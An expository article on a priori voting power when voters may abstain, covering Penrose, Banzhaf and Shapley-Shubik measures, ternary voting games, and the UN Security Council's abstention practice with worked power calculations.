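# Voting games with abstention and graded votes, and what they change in the measurement of voting power

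## Voting power with two options and with three

Voting power is a member's capacity to affect the outcome of a vote. Researchers measure it to compare the members of a council, to find out who gains and loses when a treaty changes the voting rule, and to design rules that share influence fairly. The measurement is usually a priori, meaning it uses only the voting rule and ignores the voters' known preferences, alliances and skill in argument. Such a measure describes the power that the rule gives each member before anyone knows what the votes will be about, so it is of little help in predicting a particular vote.

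A member's voting power can differ a good deal from its share of the votes. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) starts with a council in which three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and a simple majority decides. Any two members together have a majority and no member has one alone, so the member with 15 percent is exactly as powerful as the member with 48.

Most work on voting power assumes that a voter can only vote yes or no. Members of real councils also abstain, stay away from the meeting or give a grade, and the effect of these choices depends on the rule. An abstention may count as a no, as a yes, or as something different from both. Adding a third option to the model changes the measured voting power even in a committee of three, which is small enough to work through by hand.

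### The binary game

A binary game is a voting rule in which each voter says yes or no and the proposal passes or fails (in the literature, a simple voting game). The rule assigns an outcome to every vote profile, which is a complete list of what each voter chose. With n voters there are 2ⁿ possible profiles, so three voters can produce eight and six voters can produce 64. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) require such a rule to meet three conditions: a unanimous yes passes, a unanimous no fails, and a proposal that passes still passes if one of its opponents switches to yes. The last condition is called monotonicity.

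The most common way to specify a binary game is with weights and a quota. Each voter has a number of votes, and a proposal passes when the total on the yes side reaches the quota. The notation [3; 2, 1, 1] describes a committee with a quota of three, in which voter A has two votes and voters B and C have one each. A proposal passes if A and B, A and C, or all three support it.

A larger example is the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, which began in 1958 with the rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference. The other weights are all even, so if the other governments in favour fell short of the twelve votes needed, they had at most ten, and Luxembourg could only raise the total to eleven.

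Some binary games cannot be represented by weights. Napel gives an example with six voters, who can be pictured as three couples. A proposal passes if both partners in at least one couple say yes. Let A and B be one couple and C and D another. If weights for this rule existed, each couple would reach the quota, so the four weights would add up to at least twice the quota. But A and C together fail, and so do B and D, so the same four weights would also add up to less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction. For this reason, the standard measures of power use the list of passing profiles and do not need weights.

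### Measuring power with yes and no

A voter is decisive if they could change the outcome by changing only their own vote. In the committee [3; 2, 1, 1], A is decisive whenever at least one of B and C says yes, because the proposal then passes if A says yes and fails if A says no. B is decisive only when A says yes and C says no.

A voter's Penrose measure is the probability that the voter is decisive when each of the others independently votes yes or no with equal probability. B and C can cast four combinations of votes, and A is decisive in three, so A's measure is 3/4. B and C have 1/4 each. For the 1958 Council, Felsenthal and Machover give 5/16 for each of the three large members, 3/16 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg.

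Lionel Penrose, who proposed the measure in 1946, started with a voter's success rate, which is how often the outcome matches the voter's vote. Luxembourg was successful in half of all profiles by luck alone. To remove the effect of luck, Penrose doubled the success rate and subtracted one, which gives the probability of being decisive. In the small committee, A is successful in seven of the eight profiles, and twice 7/8 minus one is again 3/4.

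Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, defined a whole voting body's power to act as the share of all vote profiles in which a proposal passes. This share is 3/8 in the committee [3; 2, 1, 1] and 14/64, or about 22 percent, in the 1958 Council.

Felsenthal and Machover connect the two quantities with a thought experiment. An outsider who knows nothing about the members' views will gain a million pounds if the committee passes a proposal and lose a million if it does not. The committee's power to act is 3/8, so the outsider loses £250,000 on average. If the outsider buys A's vote and casts it for yes, the proposal passes with probability 3/4 and the outsider gains £500,000 on average. A's vote is worth the difference, £750,000, which is A's Penrose measure times a million pounds.

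The American jurist John Banzhaf rediscovered the idea in 1965 without knowing Penrose's work, and was interested only in the ratio of one voter's power to another's. The Banzhaf index rescales the voters' counts of decisive positions so that they add up to one. The counts in the small committee are three, one and one, so the index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. The index is still one of the most common measures, and *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) applies it to the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund.

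Because of the rescaling, a voter's Banzhaf index can rise while its probability of being decisive falls. This happened to Ireland between 1981 and 1986, when Spain and Portugal joined the Council, because the other old members' probabilities fell more. Felsenthal and Machover therefore advise using the index only to compare voters under the same rule. They also warn against adding up Penrose measures. The figures for France, Germany and Belgium in 1958 sum to 13/16, but if the three had agreed always to vote as a bloc, the bloc's measure would have been 3/4.

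Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different measure in 1954. Suppose that the voters line up in a random order and say yes one after another. The voter whose yes first gives the proposal enough support to pass settles the outcome. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter settles the outcome. Three people can line up in six orders. A settles the outcome in the four orders where A comes second or third, B only in A, B, C, and C only in A, C, B. The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

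The values 2/3 and 3/5 differ because they reflect two ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover trace the Shapley-Shubik index to a theory of bargaining in which it estimates each player's expected payoff, whereas Penrose's measure concerns influence over what the body decides. The two measures often give similar patterns, but *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* reports a lasting disagreement between them for bodies with several powerful members and many small equal ones, and recommends against using the Shapley-Shubik index for such bodies.

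### Adding abstention

A ternary game is a voting rule in which each voter says yes, abstains or says no, and the proposal passes or fails. A vote profile splits the voters into those who say yes, those who abstain and those who say no, in descending order of support. Any of these groups may be empty. With n voters there are 3ⁿ profiles, so three voters have 27 possible profiles, compared with eight when they can't abstain.

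*A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed* (Lindner 2008) gives the formal definition. Each voter chooses 1 (yes), 0 (abstention) or −1 (no). A proposal passes if everyone votes yes and fails if everyone votes no. If a proposal passes, it must still pass when some voters raise their support and none lower it, whether the change is from no to abstention or from abstention to yes. This condition orders the three options, with abstention between no and yes. A referendum with a minimum turnout can violate it.

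In *Abstentions in the German Bundesrat and ternary decision rules in weighted voting*, Birkmeier, Käufl and Pukelsheim (2011) add the condition that a proposal fails when everybody abstains, because they think it impractical to pass a proposal without a single yes vote.

Decisiveness must be defined more carefully with three options than with two, because each voter has two ways to change a vote instead of one. A yes voter can switch to abstention or to no, and an abstainer can switch to yes or to no. The usual convention is to count the profiles in which the proposal passes but would fail if the voter moved down one level, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no.

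To see why this works, fix the votes of everybody else and let one voter move down from yes to abstention to no. Lower support can never turn a fail into a pass, so only four sequences of outcomes are possible:

- pass, pass, pass
- pass, pass, fail
- pass, fail, fail
- fail, fail, fail

As a voter moves from yes to abstention to no while the other votes stay fixed, the outcome changes at most once. If it changes, exactly one of the two steps causes the change, and the proposal passes with a yes and fails with a no. If it does not change, yes and no lead to the same result. The number of single downward steps that defeat a proposal therefore equals the number of cases in which it passes with a yes and fails with a no. Also counting the direct jump from yes to no would count every change twice.

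Freixas and Palacios (2008), in *Probabilistic power indices for games with abstention*, prove this equality and one more. The second concerns the number of complete profiles in which a voter could alter the outcome by changing his or her vote in either direction, by one level or two. This number is exactly three times the one-level count, because a voter made decisive by the other votes is decisive whichever of the three options he or she has chosen. There are also three times as many complete profiles as combinations of the other votes, so both counts give the same probability of being decisive. The ternary Penrose measure is thus the one-level count divided by 3ⁿ⁻¹, if each voter picks each option with probability one third, an assumption that is convenient but disputed.

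### Three voters, worked in full

In a binary game where three voters have one vote each, and a proposal needs at least two yes votes to pass, a voter is decisive when the other two disagree. This happens in two of the four ways they can vote, so each voter's Penrose measure is 1/2.

When voters may abstain, this rule can be extended in at least two natural ways. A proposal might pass when it receives more yes than no votes, or it might still need two yes votes. The two rules always give the same outcome if nobody abstains. Deleting all profiles with abstentions from a ternary game leaves a binary game, which Freixas and Palacios call its projection. Both ternary games here have the same projection, so modelling only yes and no votes cannot distinguish them.

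The other two voters can now vote in nine ways. The table groups these and lists each group's outcome if the third voter says yes, abstains or says no, in that order.

| The other two votes | Ways | More yes than no | At least two yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1 | pass, pass, pass | pass, pass, pass |
| yes, abstain | 2 | pass, pass, fail | pass, fail, fail |
| yes, no | 2 | pass, fail, fail | pass, fail, fail |
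| abstain, abstain | 1 | pass, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |
| abstain, no | 2 | fail, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |
| no, no | 1 | fail, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |

Under the first rule, the third voter is decisive in the second, third and fourth rows, which cover five of the nine ways, so the Penrose measure is 5/9. Under the second rule, the voter is decisive only in the second and third rows, and the measure is 4/9.

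In the one-level count, the first rule has five decisive cases. The outcome changes at the step from yes to abstention in three of them and at the step from abstention to no in the other two, so abstention is a distinct option. For example, when one colleague votes yes and the other abstains, a third voter who is mildly in favour can let the proposal pass by abstaining and can stop it only by voting no. Under the rule of two yes votes, the outcome changes at the step from yes to abstention in all four decisive cases. The second and third outcomes are the same in every row of the table, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Birkmeier and colleagues call abstentions under the first rule true abstentions and those under the second pseudo abstentions.

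The same test works for any ternary game. If changing a voter's abstention to a no does not change the outcome in any profile, abstaining is equivalent to voting no for that voter. If changing it to a yes never changes the outcome, abstaining is equivalent to voting yes. The voter has three usefully distinct options only if each change alters the outcome in at least one profile.

In a weighted ternary game, each voter can have one weight for a yes and another for a no, and an abstention counts as zero. Under the first rule, a yes adds one, a no subtracts one, and a proposal passes if the total reaches one. Under the second, a yes still adds one, but a no adds nothing and the total must reach two. A no then has the same effect as an abstention, so voters effectively have only two options.

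The second rule gives 4/9 and the binary game 1/2, although both require two yes votes, only because the random voting differs. With three equally likely options, each voter says yes one time in three, so the other two voters are slightly less likely to split into one yes and one non-yes. The effect has the same direction at other rates of abstention. If each voter abstains with probability t and is otherwise equally likely to vote yes or no, the Penrose measure is (1 + t²)/2 where more yes than no suffices and (1 − t²)/2 where two yes votes are necessary. Both equal 1/2 when nobody abstains, and the difference between them grows as abstention becomes more common.

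The power to act differs too. It is 1/2 in the binary game, 10/27 under the rule of more yes than no, and 7/27 under the rule of two yes votes. The Banzhaf index does not show these differences because it measures only relative power, which is 1/3 for every voter in all three games since the voters are interchangeable.

Penrose's link between power and success also holds in ternary games, but with different constants. Freixas and Palacios count an abstainer as neither successful nor unsuccessful, and find that the success rate is one third plus one third of the Penrose measure. The success rate is therefore 14/27 under the first rule and 13/27 under the second.

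The two ternary rules differ much more in large bodies. In *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option*, Kurth (2008) studied whole electorates under the rule that a proposal passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes. With n voters, the chance of being decisive is close to √(2/(πn)) in the binary game and √(3/(πn)) in the ternary one, which is about 22 percent higher. The increase is what one would expect if a third of the electorate abstained and each remaining vote counted for more. Both chances are inversely proportional to the square root of n, so abstention does not change the ratio between the power of a citizen in a small country and one in a large country. Kurth concludes that abstention does not change the argument for square-root voting weights in the EU Council.

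No such stability holds if abstaining has the same effect as voting no. For 101 voters, the probability of being decisive is about 0.08 in the binary game and 0.097 in the game with abstention where a proposal passes if it gets more yes than no votes. If the proposal instead needs 51 yes votes, the probability drops to about 0.0002. When each voter has a one-in-three chance of voting yes, the other hundred cast about 33 yes votes on average, and hardly ever the 50 that would make the last voter decisive. The drop shows how much can depend on the way a model handles abstention, though 0.0002 is not a fact about any actual assembly.

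### Where the ternary game came from

The case for a third option is much older than the mathematics. Machover's *Response to Braham and Steffen* quotes Jeremy Bentham's *Essay on Political Tactics*, which proposed a third list for "the neuters" beside the lists of ayes and noes. Bentham thought that making someone in doubt vote yes or no forces them to lie. A recorded neutral vote, unlike an absence, would also expose the voter to public judgment.

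Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, found that virtually the whole literature on voting power used a model in which abstention is not a separate option. The exceptions treated abstention only briefly. According to Zwicker (2009), in *Anonymous Voting Rules with Abstention*, Peter Fishburn's work of 1973 seems to be the earliest to take abstention seriously. Fishburn treated collective approval and disapproval symmetrically, which leaves out rules with a built-in bias against passing a motion, such as requiring two yes votes in a committee of three. Lindner (2005), in *Voting Games with Abstention*, describes the ternary game as an extension of Fishburn's work.

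Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, came closer to the modern definition. He described a rule by listing pairs of groups. If the members of the first group vote for a change and those of the second abstain, the change goes through whatever the rest do. He also required that a successful pair stay successful when support grows. His examples include an absolute majority and a relative majority, which for three voters are the two ternary rules in the table. He wanted to know when a society under majority rule reaches a stable outcome if people hesitate to vote for an improvement that a later majority might replace with something worse, and he did not measure voting power.

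In 1997, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover defined the ternary game in general and extended both classic indices to it. The Banzhaf index carried over almost directly, but the Shapley-Shubik index had to be reformulated first. They also determined the most responsive ternary rules for every number of voters, meaning the rules under which the voters' chances of being decisive add up to the largest total. They showed that these rules are more responsive than the most responsive binary rules.

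A proof by Birkmeier and colleagues explains the result. In each profile, the margin is the number of voters who got their way minus the number who did not. The average margin over all profiles, divided by the probability that a voter does not abstain, equals the sum of the Penrose measures. The margin in any profile is largest when the outcome follows the larger of the yes and no camps, which always happens if proposals pass when they have more yes than no votes. Under this rule, the sum in the committee of three is 5/3, compared with 3/2 in the binary game and 4/3 under the rule of two yes votes. The difference between 5/3 and 4/3 comes from the three of the 27 profiles in which one voter says yes and the other two abstain, because the rule of two yes votes rejects the proposal in those profiles.

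## The UN Security Council's rule as written, as practised and as reported

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for limited terms. A permanent member can veto most decisions by voting no, but a proposal can still pass if a permanent member abstains. The Council's voting rule is therefore a ternary game in practice, although the text of the UN Charter suggests a binary one and many authors on voting power have described it that way.

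### What the Charter requires

Article 27 of the Charter gives each member one vote. Procedural decisions need yes votes from any nine members. Under Article 27(3), all other decisions need nine yes votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The threshold was originally seven, because the Council began with eleven members, six of them elected. In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted amendments that enlarged the Council and raised the threshold. They came into force on 31 August 1965, after two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Council, had ratified them.

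Taken literally, Article 27(3) allows a proposal to pass only if all five permanent members and at least four elected members vote yes. An abstention then has the same effect as a no, whoever abstains, so the rule is a binary game. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, show how to find weights for it. If each elected member has one vote and each permanent member has x votes, four permanent members and all ten elected members must fall short of the quota, while five permanent members and four elected members must reach it. So 4x + 10 must be less than 5x + 4, and x must be greater than six. The smallest whole number that works is seven, which gives a quota of 39.

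The Charter provides for one kind of abstention. When the Council deals with the peaceful settlement of a dispute, a member that is a party to the dispute must abstain. Governments accepted from the start that this obligatory abstention could not block a decision, since otherwise a permanent member could veto a proposal by obeying the requirement to abstain. They had not agreed on the effect of a voluntary abstention by a permanent member.

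### How abstention ceased to count as a veto

In *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, an update to their handbook on the Council's procedure, Sievers and Daws (2020) write that the future permanent members gave the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drafted the Charter, the impression that each of them would have to vote yes. Some legal scholars who wrote soon afterwards read Article 27(3) the same way. In private, however, the five governments were still debating the effect of a voluntary abstention and sometimes changed their positions. The Council settled the question through its practice in meetings.

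In an early case, on 29 April 1946, the Soviet representative abstained on a draft resolution about Spain, observing that a negative vote "would make its adoption impossible". The draft received enough yes votes and became resolution 4. In August 1947 the British representative abstained on a resolution about Indonesia and asked the Council not to treat the abstention as a veto. The Council's president, who represented Syria, answered that members had long accepted that "an abstention is not considered a veto". The president took the Charter's concurring votes to mean the votes of those permanent members who took part, and no member objected.

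In 1948 China abstained on a resolution about Kashmir, France on one about Indonesia and the United States on one about Palestine, and the Council adopted all three. By the end of that year, each of the five permanent members had let a resolution pass by abstaining, which made it hard for any of them to object when another did the same.

The practice soon covered other ways of not voting. According to Felsenthal and Machover, since 1947 the Council has not counted a permanent member's not taking part in a vote as a veto, and since 1950 it has not counted absence from the meeting as one either. The Soviet representative was absent in July 1950 when the Council made its decision on the Korean War.

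South Africa challenged the practice two decades later. The Council had asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, in a resolution on which two permanent members abstained. South Africa argued that the resolution lacked the concurring votes the Charter requires, so the Court had no valid request to answer. The Court rejected this argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971). It found that the Council's presidents and members, in particular the permanent ones, had consistently treated voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution. The Court added that to block a resolution, "a permanent member has only to cast a negative vote".

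The judges added that the practice had continued unchanged after the amendment of 1965. The amendment makes this stronger evidence, because it replaced "seven" with "nine" in Article 27(3) and so gave the UN's members a chance to clarify the sentence. They left the words about concurring votes as they were, although the Council had not applied them literally for almost twenty years.

South Africa also complained that the Council had ignored the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain. The judges answered that this rule applies only if the Council has first determined that a dispute exists, but the Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation". A permanent member therefore keeps its veto until the Council decides that the member is a party to a dispute.

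The legal standing of the practice is not entirely settled. Sievers and Daws report that the Court's interpretation has become definitive. Felsenthal and Machover prefer to call it a de facto interpretation, because it did not come from an authority whose rulings are legally binding, and they suggest that this may be why nobody has amended the Charter to match. Both sources agree that, in practice, a proposal on a matter of substance passes if at least nine members vote yes and no permanent member votes no.

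### Why abstention works differently for permanent and elected members

An elected member has no veto, so its vote can affect the outcome only by counting towards the nine yes votes required. Its abstention therefore has the same effect as a no. A permanent member's yes also counts towards the nine, but its no defeats the proposal regardless of the count. Its abstention neither adds to the count nor defeats the proposal.

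The table fixes the votes of fourteen members and shows the outcome if the fifteenth votes yes, abstains or votes no, in that order. It leaves out cases where a permanent member among the fourteen votes no, because the proposal then fails whatever the fifteenth does.

| Yes votes among the other fourteen | Remaining member is permanent | Remaining member is elected |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or more | pass, pass, fail | pass, pass, pass |
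| Exactly eight | pass, fail, fail | pass, fail, fail |
| Seven or fewer | fail, fail, fail | fail, fail, fail |

For an elected member, abstaining and voting no lead to the same outcome in every row. A permanent member's abstention has the same effect as a yes when nine others support the proposal, and the same effect as a no when exactly eight do. In the terms of Birkmeier and colleagues, permanent members have true abstentions and elected members have only pseudo abstentions. Felsenthal and Machover therefore model the Council with three options for each permanent member and two for each elected member.

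A permanent member has the same effect on the result whether it abstains, is present but does not vote, or stays away. Machover points out that these are different acts, and that the difference can matter in a legislature with a quorum, where an abstaining member normally counts as present and an absent one does not. In the Council, three options are enough to describe how votes determine outcomes.

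Weights can also represent the practised rule if a yes and a no may have different weights. For example, a yes can add one, a permanent member's no can subtract six, and an elected member's no can add nothing, with a proposal passing if the total reaches nine. If a permanent member votes no, the total is at most eight (fourteen minus six), even if the other fourteen members all vote yes.

Peter Fishburn's 1973 model of abstention, in which a proposal passes when its supporters outweigh its opponents, cannot represent the Council. If any one member votes yes and the other fourteen abstain, the proposal fails in the Council, but in Fishburn's model it would pass if the lone supporter had any weight. To match the Council, the model would have to give every member zero weight, and then no proposal could pass.

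The literal rule and the practised rule give the same result whenever all fifteen members vote yes or no, which Freixas and Palacios describe as having the same projection. They differ only when a permanent member abstains. The literal rule requires yes votes from all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members, so a proposal can pass with seven combinations of yes totals from the two groups. Felsenthal and Machover list 27 for the practised rule, including two in which no permanent member votes yes.

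### Resolutions that passed without the support of all five

Until the Council grew, no proposal could pass without a yes vote from at least one permanent member, because passage took seven votes and there were only six elected members. Passage now takes nine votes, which the ten elected members can supply alone. They first did so on 15 December 1973, when all ten voted for resolution 344, on a peace conference for the Middle East. China did not take part in the vote, and the other four permanent members abstained. The literal rule requires yes votes from all five permanent members, so the draft would have failed under it.

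On 10 January 2020 the Council came close to repeating this when it adopted Resolution 2504, which extended the authorisation of two crossing points for humanitarian aid into Syria. China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, for differing reasons, and France and the ten elected members voted yes. Sievers and Daws found only three earlier resolutions, from 1965, 1969 and 1973, on which four permanent members had abstained.

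Some observers wondered whether resolution 2504 would have failed if France had also abstained, because no permanent member would then have concurred. Under the practised rule, it would still have passed, with ten votes in favour, one more than necessary, and none against. In the actual vote, each of the five permanent members was in the top row of the table, where the proposal passes with a yes or an abstention and only a no stops it. No elected member was decisive, because the other members supplied ten yes votes.

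On 17 November 2025, the Council adopted resolution 2803 on Gaza with thirteen votes in favour and abstentions from China and Russia. Either country could have defeated the resolution by voting no. Under the rule as written, each abstention would also have counted as a veto.

Abstentions by permanent members can also help defeat a proposal. In 1993, 1996 and 2000, four of the five abstained on drafts about Bosnia, the UN force in Lebanon and the Middle East, and each draft failed because it did not get enough yes votes. If any of the four had voted no instead, the draft would still have failed.

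### How scholars described the rule

Authors on voting power have long used the Council as a real example of the theory. Felsenthal and Machover examine how these authors described its rule in *Models and reality*, a chapter reprinted in revised form in Holler and Nurmi's *Power, Voting, and Voting Power* (2013). They list eight works, published between 1962 and 1989, that present the rule as if every permanent member had to vote yes, and add that there are others. The authors include Lloyd Shapley, James Coleman, Steven Brams and William Riker, some of the best-known scholars in the field.

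Shapley wrote in 1962, when the Council had eleven members, that the rule [27; 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] defined its voting system accurately, "complete with vetoes". In 1988, J. P. Lambert gave the version for fifteen members, with a weight of seven for each permanent member and a quota of 39. Both sets of weights are correct for the literal text, but neither author mentioned that an abstaining permanent member does not block a resolution.

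Felsenthal and Machover found few exceptions. Alan Taylor gives the binary version in his 1995 textbook but says that he ignores abstentions for simplicity, and Philip Straffin's cautious wording of 1982 can be read the same way. Edward Bolger stated the rule correctly in 1993 and remarked that others often got it wrong. The chapter does not sample a defined body of literature, so it cannot give an error rate, but it does establish that the mistake was common among leading authors and persisted for decades.

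A theorist may have reasons to leave abstention out of a model, but they would not excuse describing the rule wrongly. Banzhaf explained in a 1965 footnote that he assumed all legislators vote, since voting is the most effective way to use their power. Some game theorists argued similarly when Felsenthal and Machover presented their work at a seminar. They held that abstainers are irrational because they do not use their full power, so a theory of rational behaviour may disregard them.

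Felsenthal and Machover reply that this argument depends on what the voters want. If the winners of a vote share a fixed prize, a voter gains nothing by abstaining. But voters often care about the decision itself, and then they may be indifferent to a proposal or unable to tell whether they would be better off if it passed. Shapley had cited the Council as a body whose members vote to acquire power. Felsenthal and Machover find it hard to see what power the yes voters acquire when a resolution passes. Their view seems more plausible for the Council, because its resolutions commit the UN to a course of action and give the supporters nothing to divide.

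Felsenthal and Machover explain the factual mistakes using Norwood Hanson and Thomas Kuhn's argument in the philosophy of science that observation is theory-laden, meaning that scientists tend to see what their theories lead them to expect. Someone who thinks of every voting rule as a choice between yes and no may see only those two options in the Council. Felsenthal and Machover compare the effect to an optical illusion. They do not attribute the mistakes to ignorance, since several of the people who made them discuss abstention in their work on other parts of social choice theory.

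In their 1954 article, Shapley and Martin Shubik noted that full attendance in the US Senate was unlikely even for important votes, but in the next paragraph they calculated power as if everyone voted. Felsenthal and Machover report that while they worked with the binary model, the descriptions in the literature made them only vaguely uneasy, and that they recognised the errors only after they had developed the ternary game. Bolger's case also fits, because his theory let each player choose among any number of alternatives, and he described the Council correctly on his first page.

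This evidence is suggestive at best. Felsenthal and Machover had a theory to promote when they recalled how they came to notice the errors, and Bolger is a single case. A simpler explanation for the error about the Council is that writers took Article 27(3) literally. A reader of the Charter who did not follow the Council's practice would make the same mistake without any theory of voting power.

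In *Misreporting rules*, Felsenthal and Machover (2001) tested their hypothesis that the binary model caused the errors. They checked introductory textbooks on international relations and American government, whose authors do not work with that model. If the hypothesis were right, these textbooks should describe the rules of the Council and of Congress correctly. Many did not, and Felsenthal and Machover considered the test inconclusive.

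The textbooks show that people can misdescribe the rule without having the binary model in mind, but the model may still have influenced the specialists who used it. Specialists who had read the Charter's text and also thought in terms of yes and no had two reasons to overlook abstention. To separate these causes, one would need to find a body whose written rule makes the role of abstention plain, and check whether specialists in voting power still misdescribe that rule more often than other authors do.

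### How often permanent members abstain

In *Misreporting rules*, Felsenthal and Machover considered a second explanation for the errors, that writers describe the rule as binary because abstention is too rare or too unimportant to mention. They found it untenable.

According to *Models and reality*, the Council adopted 1,068 resolutions from 1946 to 1997, 300 of them (28 percent) without the assent of all its permanent members. The rule as written would have blocked all 300, including those where a permanent member was absent or did not take part. The count leaves out failed drafts, so it does not measure how often permanent members abstained across all votes.

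Some important resolutions passed without the votes of all five permanent members, including the decision on Korea in 1950 and the request for the Namibia opinion. Felsenthal and Machover also mention that the United States had long made it a firm rule never to vote for a resolution condemning Israel, and that the Council occasionally adopted such resolutions while the United States abstained. Under the binary description, none of these resolutions could have passed.

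The two votes described above, from 2020 and 2025, show that permanent members still let important resolutions pass in this way. Sievers and Daws reported in April 2022 that divisive votes had become markedly more common since 2000, and especially since 2010, because some members had grown less willing to hide the Council's disagreements from the public. This trend does not by itself prove that abstentions on adopted resolutions have increased, because divisive votes also include vetoes and drafts with too few supporters. But it does not suggest that the permanent members have returned to unanimity.

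The figure of 300 is not an estimate of how many resolutions the Council would have lost under the literal rule, because governments would have behaved differently if an abstention had counted as a veto. Some that abstained would have voted yes to avoid blocking a text they could accept, and sponsors would have changed other drafts to win their support. Sievers and Daws are probably right that a strict reading would have blocked a great many resolutions, but the number cannot be determined from the voting records.

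A more serious objection is that some voters abstain only to be seen abstaining, and Felsenthal and Machover concede that the theory of voting power should perhaps disregard them. Many of the abstentions in the Council's record may be of this kind. When at least nine other members vote yes, a permanent member gets the same outcome by abstaining as by voting yes, but abstaining publicly distances it from the resolution. Such abstentions are weak evidence of whether the member's view of the proposal lay between support and opposition. They still count against the binary description, which implies that each of them would have defeated the resolution.

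## Power in the Security Council with and without abstention

Read literally, the Charter gives a permanent member of the Security Council about ten times as much voting power as an elected member. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without vetoing, and the usual figure under that rule is about two to one. The counts behind both figures are correct, but they assume different voting behaviour as well as different rules. The ratio under the rule used in practice also depends heavily on how often members abstain.

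### Counting with yes and no only

Under the rule as written, a proposal passes if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. There are 210 ways to pick exactly four elected members, 252 ways to pick five, and 210, 120, 45, 10 and 1 ways to pick six to ten. A proposal therefore passes in 848 of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 vote profiles, so the Council's power to act is 2.6 percent.

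A permanent member is decisive in all 848 profiles (combinations of votes) in which a proposal passes, since its no would defeat the proposal. An elected member is decisive only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. Felsenthal and Machover get the same number by subtraction. An elected member votes yes in 466 of the 848 passing profiles and no in the other 382. Each of those 382 would also pass if the member switched to yes, so 382 of the 466 profiles would pass without its yes, and its yes is necessary in the remaining 84.

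Over the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways the other fourteen members can vote, the Penrose measure is 0.0518 for a permanent member and 0.0051 for an elected one, a ratio of 10.1 to 1. The Banzhaf index is 16.7 percent for each permanent member and 1.7 percent for each elected one. The game can be represented by giving each permanent member a weight of seven and each elected member a weight of one, with a quota of 39, but these weights are a poor guide to the ratio of power.

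The Shapley-Shubik index produces a much larger gap between permanent and elected members. In a random voting order, an elected member settles the outcome only if it comes ninth and all five permanent members are among the eight before it. The chance of coming ninth is 1/15, and 84 of the 3,003 possible groups of eight predecessors include all the permanent members. The index is therefore about 0.19 percent for an elected member and 19.6 percent for a permanent one, a ratio of about 105 to 1.

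These calculations are still in use. In *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, Rushdi and Rushdi (2023) leave out abstention for simplicity and obtain the counts 848 and 84 with the algebra that engineers use for switching circuits.

### Three options for every member

In *Power in voting rules with abstention*, Freixas and Lucchetti (2014) count decisive positions under the rule the Council uses in practice, when all fifteen members can vote yes, abstain or vote no. They represent the rule by the weights described earlier, with a quota of nine and a weight of −6 for a permanent member's no.

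An elected member is decisive when exactly eight of the other fourteen members vote yes and no permanent member votes no. Suppose three permanent members vote yes. There are 10 ways to choose them, and the other two must abstain. Five of the nine other elected members must also vote yes, which gives 126 choices, and the remaining four can each abstain or vote no, which gives 16. This case contributes 10 × 126 × 16 = 20,160 combinations. The contributions with zero to five permanent members voting yes are 18, 720, 6,720, 20,160, 20,160 and 5,376, for a total of 53,154.

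A permanent member is decisive when at least eight of the others vote yes and none of the other four permanent members votes no. There are 69,876 such combinations with exactly eight yes votes and 38,460 with nine or more, which makes 108,336 of the 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 ways the other fourteen members can vote. If all 4,782,969 are equally likely, the Penrose measure is 0.0227 for a permanent member and 0.0111 for an elected one, a ratio of 2.04 to 1.

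The ratio falls from ten to two partly because an abstention is not a veto and partly because each member now votes yes one time in three instead of one time in two. To separate the two effects, we can apply the literal rule to voters who choose among the three options with equal probability. A permanent member is then decisive in 26,025 combinations and an elected member in 5,376, a ratio of 4.8 to 1. The fall from 10.1 to 4.8 therefore comes from yes votes becoming rarer, and the further fall to 2.0 comes from the different treatment of abstentions.

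### The mixed model

In Felsenthal and Machover's mixed model, only the permanent members can abstain, because an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote. Each elected member votes yes or no with probability 1/2, and each permanent member votes yes, votes no or abstains with probability 1/3. Felsenthal and Machover call the second assumption more debatable.

The mixed model has 3⁵ × 2¹⁰ = 248,832 vote profiles, and counting is easier than in the fully ternary model. If no permanent member votes no, each of the fifteen members has two options, since permanent members vote yes or abstain and elected members vote yes or no. The number of passing profiles is therefore the number of ways to choose nine or more of the fifteen to vote yes, which is 9,949. An elected member is decisive when exactly eight of the other fourteen vote yes, which happens in 3,003 ways. A permanent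 member is decisive when at least eight of the other fourteen vote yes, which happens in 3,003 + 3,473 = 6,476 ways.

These raw counts are not comparable because they are out of different totals, so the similarity between their ratio, 2.2 to 1, and the fully ternary result is misleading. The members other than a given permanent member can vote in 3⁴ × 2¹⁰ = 82,944 ways, and the members other than a given elected member in 3⁵ × 2⁹ = 124,416 ways. Dividing each count by its total gives Penrose measures of 0.078 for a permanent member and 0.024 for an elected member, a ratio of 3.2 to 1.

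Counting complete profiles confirms this. A permanent member has three possible votes for each of its 6,476 combinations, so it is decisive in 19,428 complete profiles. An elected member has two possible votes for each of its 3,003 combinations, so it is decisive in 6,006. Both counts are now out of the same 248,832 profiles, and their ratio is again 3.2 to 1.

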